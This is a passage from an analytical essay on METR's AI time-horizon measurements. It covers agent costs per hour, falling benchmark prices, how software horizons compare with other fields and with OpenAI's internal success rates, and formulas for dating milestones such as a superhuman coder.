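METR's trend could partly reflect rising spending. If each new model reaches a longer horizon only because it uses far more computing power, the best horizon could keep doubling while the work became too expensive for anyone to buy. Ord looked into this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025).

He calculated an agent's "hourly" cost by dividing the cost of a task at its 50% horizon by the number of hours a human would need for that task. If the horizon and the total cost both triple, the hourly cost stays the same. It rises only if the total cost grows faster than the horizon.

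Ord used a chart, published with METR's GPT-5 results, that shows the horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending. The total cost of METR's tests would have been a poor guide to what each result had to cost, because METR runs each model until more spending stops helping, and sometimes far past that point.

On that chart every model has a "sweet spot", the budget at which *c*/*h* is lowest. Below that budget, spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by more than 1%, and above it by less than 1%. The hourly cost at the sweet spot ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The models cost much more near the top of their range. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where it began to level off, and GPT-5 cost $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time, o3 cost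 $350 an hour, almost three times as much as the engineer.

Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, practical use would fall increasingly far behind METR's trend.

The evidence looks weaker than that, because the chart covers few models and Ord didn't plot their costs against release dates. The newer OpenAI models had the highest estimated costs, but METR had based their prices on those of the older o1, and Ord warned that their true costs might be several times lower.

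Dividing the budget by the horizon can also greatly overstate the hourly cost of ordinary work at the horizon, because the budget is the most an agent may spend on a task, not what it usually spends. Suppose a limit of $20 lets an agent complete some four-hour tasks, and those successes raise its 50% horizon to two hours. Ord's method gives an hourly cost of $10. But the agent might complete a typical two-hour task for $2, or $1 an hour. The size of the overstatement can differ between models, which makes the trend hard to trust.

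### Falling prices and growing bills

Once a model has reached a given level of ability, the price of that ability falls quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that the price fell about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later.

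Other estimates of the decline are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year on a range of benchmarks that included software engineering. It also found that much of the progress in top scores required more expensive models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used posted prices from across the market instead of the cheapest option, and found that the price of a given quality only about halved each year. The price buyers paid per completed task had stopped falling, because models that reason at length drove up token use faster than the price per token fell.

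These rates allow an estimate of how long Ord's problem would last for any one ability. Suppose a new agent costs $350 for each hour of human work it replaces, as o3 does at its full horizon, and the engineer costs $120. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the agent would match the engineer's price after about five months. At 5-fold a year it would take eight months, and if prices only halved each year, about a year and a half. The delay might be shorter, because Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level, at about 75-fold a year. But most of these benchmarks consist of questions or games, and the price of long agent tasks may not fall as fast.

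Meanwhile, the heaviest users are spending more and more. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is twice what a junior AI researcher would earn in an eight-hour day at the $150 an hour METR assumed. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) put the top researchers' use at up to $23,000 a day. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimated the growth in total use. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, so the real cost is lower.

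A bill of $2,400 is compatible with physics problems that cost $2.33 each, because the bill depends on how much work people give agents as well as on the price. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten jobs a day at $10 each. A year later, after a 13-fold fall in price, the same ten jobs cost less than $8 in total. If the researcher now also runs 200 harder jobs a day at $12 each, the daily bill is about $2,400. Almost all of that pays for work that agents couldn't do a year earlier or that wasn't worth paying for then.

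### What a cost-aware definition would have to state

A cost-aware horizon would need a limit on the AI as well as a clock on the human. One version would let an agent spend at most a fixed share of what the person would earn, and take no longer than the person. If *w* is the person's hourly wage and *r* is the share, the horizon would be the longest task length *t* for which

P(success, with cost ≤ *r* × *w* × *t* and running time ≤ *t*) ≥ 50%

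This example uses the same two invented systems, with a wage of $100 an hour, and assumes that both are fast enough. If *r* is 1, the agent may cost as much as the person. System B then has a horizon of at least 12 hours, since its cost of $1,000 is less than the person's $1,200, and System A has a horizon of four hours. If *r* is 0.1, A can still do two-hour tasks, because its cost of $10 is within the $20 limit, but B is too expensive at every length in the table. The same limit could be added to t-AGI, which would then require a system to beat most experts without costing more than a stated share of their pay.

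The definition would also have to give the date of the prices, because otherwise a company could lengthen its model's horizon by cutting the price. The choice of prices affected a result on *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures that allows one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. It also disproved a third, but the testers didn't count it because the attempt had cost $405 at Astra's actual prices. They had used another model's prices as a stand-in because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's. Counting FLOP instead of dollars would avoid this problem, but companies rarely publish how many their models use.

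Cost estimates also depend on which expenses are counted. METR includes the agent's experiments, which cost far more than the model in most of its NanoGPT runs. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that the price of finished work should also include retries, the scaffold, and the person who approves the result, and expected that price to fall much more slowly. If that person is paid $150 an hour, a 15-minute check costs $37.50, about 16 times Astra's average cost per physics problem.

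## Whether software horizons carry over to other work

A t-AGI has to beat experts at most cognitive tasks, but METR's time horizon comes mainly from software tasks that a computer can score. Most paid work isn't like that. A manager, for example, spends the day dealing with other people, and no script can check whether the day went well. Horizons in such work are probably much shorter than in software. For forecasting, whether this gap is growing matters more than its size.

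Suppose software horizons double every four months, and the horizon in some other field is one-fiftieth as long. If that field also doubles every four months, it reaches each horizon after a constant delay of 5.6 doublings, or just under two years. But if it doubles every eight months, the ratio between the two horizons nearly triples every year, and a forecast for that field based on software gets worse the further ahead it goes.

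### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons on nine existing benchmarks in areas such as science questions, competition mathematics and computer use. Often only an AI's overall score was public. In those cases METR assumed that the AI's success rate fell as steeply with task length as on METR's own tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

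The human times are rough. Thomas Kwa, a lead researcher on the original time-horizon paper, timed himself on 28 competition problems. For programming puzzles, he used his times from preparing for job interviews. METR advises treating each benchmark's result as fairly noisy.

On science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best horizons in 2025 were 50 to just over 200 minutes, and they were doubling every two to six months. METR's software tasks were in the middle of this group. When agents had to use websites and desktop programs as a person does, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind, which is what a constant 50-fold gap would produce.

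Some of that gap may come from agents' trouble with clicking accurately. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, more than 75% of the failures that its developers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Better clicking could close much of the gap quickly. But inaccurate clicking might not explain the poor results on WebArena, where agents get the underlying structure of a web page and not just a picture of it.

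Self-driving is the main exception to the similar growth rates. METR took the average distance that Tesla's software covered before the driver took over, converted it to minutes and found a doubling time of about 20 months. If the time horizon for software tasks doubles every four months, its ratio to the driving horizon grows about fivefold a year. But the data comes from drivers who decide when to switch the system on, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. The slow growth may therefore reflect Tesla's product more than the difficulty of driving.

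None of the nine benchmarks showed growth clearly slower than exponential. This gives some support to extrapolating from software, but the benchmarks cover a narrow range of fields. METR points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either.

The benchmarks may also have measured each field when AI was improving unusually quickly in it. In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR explained that benchmark developers mostly write tasks that AI can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. A field where AI will make no progress for ten years is less likely to get a benchmark. Once a task can be scored automatically, AI companies can also train on similar tasks, so finding a way to measure a field may itself speed up AI's progress in it.

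### Tasks that don't get harder with length

A time horizon is meaningful only if longer tasks are harder for the AI. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. This doesn't mean that the model could do two days of human work, because a person with a video player can skip to the right scene. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes about as many steps to answer as a question about a short one.

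Most of a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so METR also tested whether the length of the relevant footage matters. It ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs, and that length made almost no difference either.

A similar result in software is harder to explain, because the skills tested seem close to those in METR's own tasks. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, each with the price a client paid. Price should roughly follow the hours involved, yet the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relation to price. In January 2026, the METR researcher who wrote the note on limitations still didn't know why.

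When success hardly depends on task length, a small improvement can move the length at which a system succeeds half the time from seconds to days, so the horizon is not very informative. Ngo's definition works better for such tasks because we can still test whether a system answers questions about a video better than most experts who have ten minutes to look at it.

### Clean tasks and messy ones

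METR's software tasks are also tidier than most software work. Kwa and colleagues listed five differences. Their tasks are scored automatically and involve no other people or agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. The environment also changes only when the agent changes it, whereas a programmer's colleague may edit the same file.

They then rated each task that takes a person at least a minute on 16 such "messiness" factors. The tasks averaged only 3.2 out of 16. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

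No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of the tasks. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this should have been METR's headline result, because these are the most realistic tasks in the set. He is right that the main chart alone gives readers too favourable an impression of what those models could do at work. But Kwa and colleagues also found that although models did worse on the messier tasks, they improved at a similar pace on these and the cleaner ones. Even the messiest tasks tested were much less messy than writing a research paper.

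Automatic scoring also leaves out a lot. A program can pass every test and still be so badly organised that nobody wants to maintain it. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. METR gives this as one reason why an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

METR has no tasks in which the agent exchanges messages with a person. This omission matters more as tasks get longer, because most projects that take people months involve working with others. In its January note, METR asks what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that the AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone, and METR's tasks can't show which.

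### Witkin's case against the trend

Witkin's larger claim is that METR's data can't support a trend at all. He objects that the baseliners came mostly through the professional networks of METR's staff, and that METR paid them $50–100 an hour, so working slowly earned them more. METR also offered bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest, but only one person per task could win the speed bonus. He also cites METR's finding that the people who maintained its code were 5 to 18 times faster than baseliners on the same problems.

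Witkin rejects the usual reply that errors like these shift every horizon by the same factor. He argues that specialists might finish the long tasks in a fraction of the recorded time, while very short tasks leave little room to be faster. If so, the true range of task lengths is narrower than METR thinks, and progress along it is slower.

METR answers that this doesn't matter much because its tasks span such a wide range of lengths, a factor of roughly 10,000 or about 13 doublings. If the longest tasks really took a tenth of the recorded time and the shortest were correct, the range would still cover ten doublings, and a seven-month doubling time would become a little over nine months. This is a good defence of the long-run trend but a weaker one for recent progress, which covers only the top of the range. METR's note acknowledges that errors in the estimated lengths of its longer tasks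 could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

But some of Witkin's evidence also suggests that METR could underestimate progress. He quotes METR's observation that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Suppose this takes five minutes on every task. A 10-minute task then contains five minutes of real work, and an 8-hour task contains nearly eight hours. METR would count the 8-hour task as 48 times as long as the 10-minute one, though it contains 95 times as much real work, and would underestimate progress between them by about one doubling.

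Witkin's objection that models had seen many of the tasks in training is weaker now that METR has found that the public tasks have little effect on most models' horizons. He concludes that the graph "cannot be saved". One reader replied that critics should instead predict how far the trend will fail to generalise, and noted that some had expected it not to hold at all outside software. The study of nine benchmarks is evidence against that expectation.

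### Work that needs judgment

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included work that no automatic test can score. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

Models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar was lower than usefulness to METR. Two verbal grades also don't give a doubling time, so nobody can say whether judgment is improving as fast as programming. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

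Judgment may fall behind because it is harder to train. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Scoring is easy when a computer can check a proof or run a program. It is much harder when the task is choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good, and experts may disagree.

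Epoch AI found that AI capabilities had recently accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. Progress didn't accelerate on WeirdML V2, a benchmark where models have no external tools. Companies haven't focused on that set-up in recent training, so the result fits the idea that progress accelerated where they did focus, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for the benchmark.

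### Success rates inside AI companies

Data from real use avoids some of the problems with benchmarks, because the tasks are jobs that somebody wanted done. OpenAI publishes estimates of how often its coding agents finish research tasks for its own staff without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for two ranges of task length:

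| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These numbers are much lower than you would expect from METR's horizons. A model with a 40-hour horizon, the figure one report gives for GPT-6 Astra, should succeed at well over half of four-hour tasks. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set.

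The type of work matters more than its length. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The odds of success differ 11-fold between these two kinds of work, whereas moving from the table's shorter range to its longer one cut the October odds by only about a third. If the odds kept falling with length at that rate, a task would have to become about 40 times longer to lower them as much as switching from monitoring to serving code does. The two kinds of work may also differ in length, so type may not account for all of the difference. Still, a single horizon for "AI research" hides nearly as much variation as METR found between whole fields.

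Counting only unaided successes is also a stricter standard than counting all successes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes earlier OpenAI data in which more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, which could bias the success rates in either direction. People who know the agents well will avoid giving them hopeless jobs, which raises the rate. But as agents improve, the same people start to delegate harder tasks of the same length, which holds the rate down and hides some of the progress. A benchmark doesn't have this problem because its tasks stay the same from one model to the next.

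Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, similarly found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He compared horizons at an 80% success rate. For comparable models, the horizon implied by benchmarks was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, he put the benchmark-based horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

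The success rates in the table roughly support his figure for OpenAI. Fitting a METR-style curve to the two October results, using the middle of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is less certain because it is far shorter than any task in the table.

The first of three objections in Naam's addendum concerns the index he used. METR hasn't measured 80% horizons for all of these models, so he inferred them from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The inferred horizon of 26.7 hours looks too high. METR measured an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the best horizon would have had to double every six or seven weeks. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have reached about four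 and a half hours, which is 22 times OpenAI's internal figure instead of 133 times. Using the index is therefore a serious problem for the largest ratios, but less of a problem for the ratio of 33.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because it hasn't published comparable figures, and he criticises it for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from a report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. A lead for Anthropic might change the conclusion for the industry as a whole, but it couldn't explain why OpenAI's agents do so much worse on OpenAI's tasks than benchmarks imply for comparable models.

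The last objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. METR tries to remove such tasks from its set, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist or to make an unworkable idea work. If one in five delegated tasks is impossible, even a perfect agent can succeed at only 80% of them. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks are impossible at every length, leaving them out raises the estimated 80% horizon in October from 16 minutes to 34. If 30% are impossible, it rises to about 77 minutes. So impossible tasks could easily account for a factor of two, and perhaps five, but not 33.

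The way each side counts hours could matter more than any of these. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled outsider. If OpenAI's estimates assume one of its own researchers, who already knows the code, each of its hours represents much more work. METR's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than outsiders, and at those rates OpenAI's 12 minutes would correspond to between one hour and 3.6 hours on METR's scale. That would shrink the gap from a factor of 33 to a factor of two to seven, which messier tasks could plausibly explain. Most of the original gap would then be a difference in units, which would not grow over time. For a manager who wants to know how much of an employee's work an agent can take over, the employee's own hours would still be the right measure.

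### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The March and October success rates allow a rough check at both success levels:

| Internal horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
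| 80% success | 13 min | 16 min | about 19 months |
| 80% success, if 15% of tasks are impossible | 17 min | 34 min | about 7 months |

At 50% success, the internal horizon doubled almost as fast as METR's, whose doubling time has an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. If the March and October curves were both as steep as GPT-5's on METR's tasks, the internal horizon doubled every three to four months, no slower than METR's trend. At 80% success, the agents barely improved and the gap grew quickly, as Naam found.

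But the 80% result is fragile. Impossible tasks limit the success rate, and an agent near that limit can raise its rate only a little, however capable it becomes. That is why the assumption in the last row shortens the doubling time so much. All three rows come from four success rates at one company over seven months, and the mix of delegated tasks probably changed in that time.

METR wrote in 2025 that it didn't know whether horizons on real tasks differ from those on benchmarks by a constant factor or grow at a different rate. For technical work at a 50% success rate, a roughly constant factor now looks more likely. If OpenAI's October agents had a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's scale, the factor is around 18, or a delay of about 15 months if horizons double every 3.6 months. There is no comparable basis for assuming a fixed delay in work that has to be right at least 80% of the time,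 or in work like research planning and management, where only another person can judge the result.

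## How a horizon is turned into a dated milestone

To turn a time horizon into a forecast, you choose a task length that would matter and extend the trend until it reaches that length. The arithmetic is simple, but forecasters disagree about which length to choose and whether horizons will keep doubling at the same pace.

### Milestones defined by task length

METR's milestone is a 50% success rate on software tasks that take one month of work, or 167 hours. One of METR's reasons for choosing a month, quoted by AI Futures Project, is that new hires take about that long to settle in and begin to generate value. An AI with a one-month horizon might likewise learn its way around a company's code.

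*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the research behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a more demanding milestone, the "superhuman coder". This is an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The definition covers the programming in AI research but not the choice of which experiments to run.

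Nikola Jurkovic of METR and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project each estimated the 80% horizon a superhuman coder would need, before counting the extra speed. Jurkovic put it at a month and a half, and Lifland put it at 10 years. Jurkovic noted that METR's baseliners have a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might overtake people at many coding tasks long before it can do a year's work.

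Lifland thinks a six-month horizon on real work would be enough. But METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real ones, and its baseliners are slower than a company's best engineers, so he set the requirement on METR's tasks 20 times higher, at ten years. He was very unsure of this figure, and his 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a less demanding milestone, the "automated coder", which could replace an AI company's entire coding staff but doesn't have to be 30 times faster. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought this required from three years to one.

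Cotra's milestone, a "self-sufficient AI population", is not defined by task length. In January 2026, she argued in Planned Obsolescence that a good milestone should reveal how much people disagree about the future, and that phrases like "cognitive tasks" hide this disagreement. Her milestone is also tied to the danger of AIs killing everyone, since AIs that did so before they could maintain their own chips and power plants would soon stop running.

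| Milestone | Task length | Success rate | Field | What it is meant to imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-month task (METR) | 167 hours | 50% | Software | AI can pick up a job's context as a new employee does |
| Superhuman coder (Jurkovic) | 1.5 months | 80% | Coding for AI research | AI outdoes a company's programmers and greatly speeds up AI research |
| Superhuman coder (Lifland) | 10 years on METR's tasks | 80% | Coding for AI research | The same |
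| Automated coder (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | 1 year | 80% | Coding at an AI company | AI is worth more to the company than all its human programmers |
| Self-sufficient AI population (Cotra) | None | None | Everything AI needs to run and multiply | AI could survive without people |

Cotra's milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI that could run a power station doesn't count until it has the robots to do so. Extending the trend in software time horizons therefore can't date the milestone. Cotra thinks an AI population that meets it might exist within five years, but this is her overall judgment, not the output of a formula.

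### The dating formula

If horizons keep doubling at a constant pace, the date of a milestone is

date = today + *D* × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

where *D* is the doubling time. The logarithm counts the doublings still to go. For example, an AI with a 40-hour horizon needs two doublings to reach 160 hours.

A naive extrapolation by Kinniment and colleagues reaches 200 hours in July 2027. At their doubling time of 3.6 months, the trend line must have been at roughly 45 hours when they published it in November 2026. Going from there to a target of 167 hours takes 1.9 doublings.

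The table gives the date for four doubling times. The first three are the lower end, middle and upper end of METR's November estimate, and the last is the seven months METR originally reported. The other columns give the dates for harder targets.

| Doubling time | 167 hours at 50% success | At 80% success | At 50%, with a tenfold gap between tests and real work | At 80%, with the tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
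| 2.1 months | March 2027 | August 2027 | October 2027 | March 2028 |
| 3.6 months | June 2027 | February 2028 | June 2028 | February 2029 |
| 4.9 months | August 2027 | August 2028 | January 2029 | December 2029 |
| 7 months | December 2027 | May 2029 | December 2029 | April 2031 |

METR's milestone falls in 2027 even at the slowest pace, because the target is close. The doubling time matters more in the last column, where the dates are three years apart.

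The 80% column assumes that a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical of METR's first set of models. Reaching a milestone at 80% therefore takes 2.3 more doublings than at 50%, or a little over eight months at the middle pace. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was closer to a tenth of the 50% horizon, which would add about a year instead.

A tenfold gap also adds a year at the middle pace. OpenAI's internal success rates suggest an 18-fold gap, which would make the delay 15 months. These delays stay constant only if horizons on real work double as fast as horizons on tests. If they don't, applying the formula directly to real work is safer. OpenAI's internal 50% horizon was about 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026 and had been doubling every five months. At that pace it would reach 167 hours in about May 2029, though an hour in OpenAI's estimates may represent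 more work than an hour in METR's.

An error in the current horizon changes the dates less. If METR's horizons are wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, every date moves by about four months at the middle pace.

The date is just as insensitive to the target horizon. Lifland's target of 10 years is 79 times Jurkovic's month and a half, but at the 4.5-month doubling time they both used, it is reached only 28 months later. The two ends of Lifland's interval, one month and 1,200 years, are reached only a little over five years apart. A forecaster can therefore be extremely unsure what horizon an AI needs and still give a fairly narrow range of dates, as long as each doubling takes the same time.

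### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Many forecasters expect the doublings to speed up. In a *superexponential* trend, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes *D* months and each later one is a fraction *s* shorter. The time needed for all the doublings, without end, is

*D* + *D*(1 − *s*) + *D*(1 − *s*)² + … = *D*/*s*

If the first doubling of the horizon takes *D* months and each later doubling takes a fraction *s* less time than the one before, the first *n* doublings take *D*(1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*)/*s* months. This total approaches *D*/*s* as *n* grows, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. If *D* is 3.6 months and each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, that date is 36 months away.

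Starting from 45 hours in November 2026, with the next doubling taking 3.6 months, the formula gives these dates:

| Each doubling is shorter by | 167 hours | 1 working year | 10 working years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | June 2027 | July 2028 | July 2029 | Never |
| 5% | June 2027 | May 2028 | January 2029 | November 2032 |
| 10% | June 2027 | March 2028 | September 2028 | November 2029 |
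| 20% | May 2027 | December 2027 | March 2028 | May 2028 |

The value of *s* hardly affects when AI reaches a one-month horizon, but it greatly affects the dates for more distant targets. Depending on *s*, AI will reach an infinite horizon in 18 months or never.

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40–45% chance that horizons were already growing superexponentially, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last. They gave a 10% chance that each doubling would take 10% longer, and otherwise assumed a constant pace. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, the formulas alone give:

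| | Jurkovic's target, 1.5 months | Lifland's target, 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | August 2027 | April 2028 |

Their full model also added about four months for making the AI faster and cheaper, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than the ones they have released. It also assumed that AI would speed up AI research along the way. With Lifland's median settings, it gave September 2028 for a constant doubling time and January 2027 for shrinking ones, according to AI Futures Project. The first two adjustments delay the dates by about three months overall, so the research speedup must be why they are so much earlier than in the table. The group later decided that it had overestimated this speedup, partly because it hadn't allowed for software progress getting harder as the easiest improvements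 run out.

### Why doublings might get easier

The main argument for a superexponential trend rests on the idea that people use much the same abilities, such as planning and memory, for long projects of every kind. AI Futures Project infers that extending the horizon from one second to one day takes more new skills than extending it from one year to 100,000 years, although both are roughly 100,000-fold increases.

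Better recovery from errors could produce a superexponential trend. The agent in the earlier example makes an error on 1% of its steps, and its horizon is inversely proportional to the share of those errors it fails to repair. If that share falls by one percentage point at a time, each reduction lengthens the horizon by a larger proportion. A fall from 5% to 4% lengthens it by a quarter, a fall from 2% to 1% doubles it, and at 0% the horizon has no limit.

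Progress might instead halve the unrepaired share each time, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25%. The horizon would then double at every step and never become infinite. Both patterns are plausible, and the argument from general skills doesn't settle which is right.

Redwood Research expects AI's ability to recover from errors to make later doublings of the horizon easier on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check. It forecasts that at the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on such tasks if they need few new ideas. The same forecaster put the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, so a horizon of decades on one kind of programming needn't mean that AI can do everything else.

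A more abstract argument, from AI Futures Project, is that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must eventually become infinite. A physicist commenting on its blog called superexponential trends "unphysical" and replied that a superhuman AI only needs a longer horizon than one person could achieve in a lifetime. On this view, a horizon of 80,000 working hours, or a 40-year career, would be enough. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach that length in February 2030.

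The reply is stronger than it looks, because under METR's definition an AI could outperform people at every task length and still have a finite horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge this in a footnote. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, and the AI's horizon stays finite as long as its own success rate keeps falling towards zero on longer tasks.

### How much depends on one number

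*s* is a setting in the AI Futures Project's model of December 2025. With a superexponential trend, Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in about 2029. With a constant doubling time and his other settings unchanged, the date moved to 2034. When he also replaced the slower long-run doubling time with the recent one of about four months, the date became 2030. He wasn't sure that the other settings should stay the same, since the required horizon depends on what a very long horizon means.

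In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa tested the same model more severely and found that changing this one setting could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the setting well.

Past data doesn't help much in telling different kinds of growth apart, because several fit METR's results about equally well. The next milestone won't help much either. In the table above, an AI reaches 167 hours only nine days sooner if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before than it does if the pace is constant. METR's intervals are several hours wide at best, so even a perfectly timed series of model releases couldn't reveal so small a difference.

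The two trends separate at task lengths that METR can barely measure. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would give up on measuring horizons by 2027, because long tasks are so expensive to build and to time. There might then be no way to tell whether horizons were becoming infinite or still doubling. Another flat stretch in the relation between human time and difficulty, like the one Fithian and Nguyen found, would make the two trends even harder to tell apart.

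### Why the trend might slow down

The pace of doubling depends on how fast companies can increase their computing power, research staff and data. AI Futures Project expects limits on chip production, investment, hiring and energy to slow this growth at some point. In their 2025 forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that computing power would grow half as fast from 2029 unless a superhuman coder had arrived by then, because companies would struggle to keep increasing their spending on training.

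Reinforcement learning may reach a limit sooner. Companies began to use much more of it in 2024, at about the same time as horizons started to double faster. This growth required little extra computing power at first because reinforcement learning used only a small share of the total for training.

Suppose a company uses 99 units of computing power on other training and 1 on reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total from 100 units to 109, an increase of 9%. Multiplying it by ten again raises the total to 199, and a third time raises it to 1,099, more than five times the previous total. If horizons have grown quickly because of these increases, their growth should slow once reinforcement learning makes up most of the total.

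*METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 results, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Kokotajlo also thought a slowdown in those years was more likely than not. He pointed out that progress had sped up on other benchmarks too, including ones where nobody expects a superexponential trend. That fits a temporary boost from reinforcement learning better than a special property of long tasks.

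If growth returned to threefold a year from November 2026, each doubling would take about seven and a half months. AI would reach 167 hours in January 2028 instead of June 2027, and a working year in May 2030 instead of July 2028. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far, but its upper limit of 4.9 months means that one could have begun.

By contrast, AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the time the horizon takes to double, even if long tasks didn't become any easier relative to short ones. The most recent forecasts depend mainly on how strong this effect is.

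### A forecast without horizons

Because the setting for *s* had so much influence, Kwa left time horizons out of his own February 2026 model, which METR published as a research note. It forecasts the share of AI research and development that AI can automate, and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model.

The share depends on *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If *f* is the automated share, *E* is effective compute and *E*½ is the amount at which AI can automate half the work, then

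*f*/(1 − *f*) = (*E*/*E*½)^*v*

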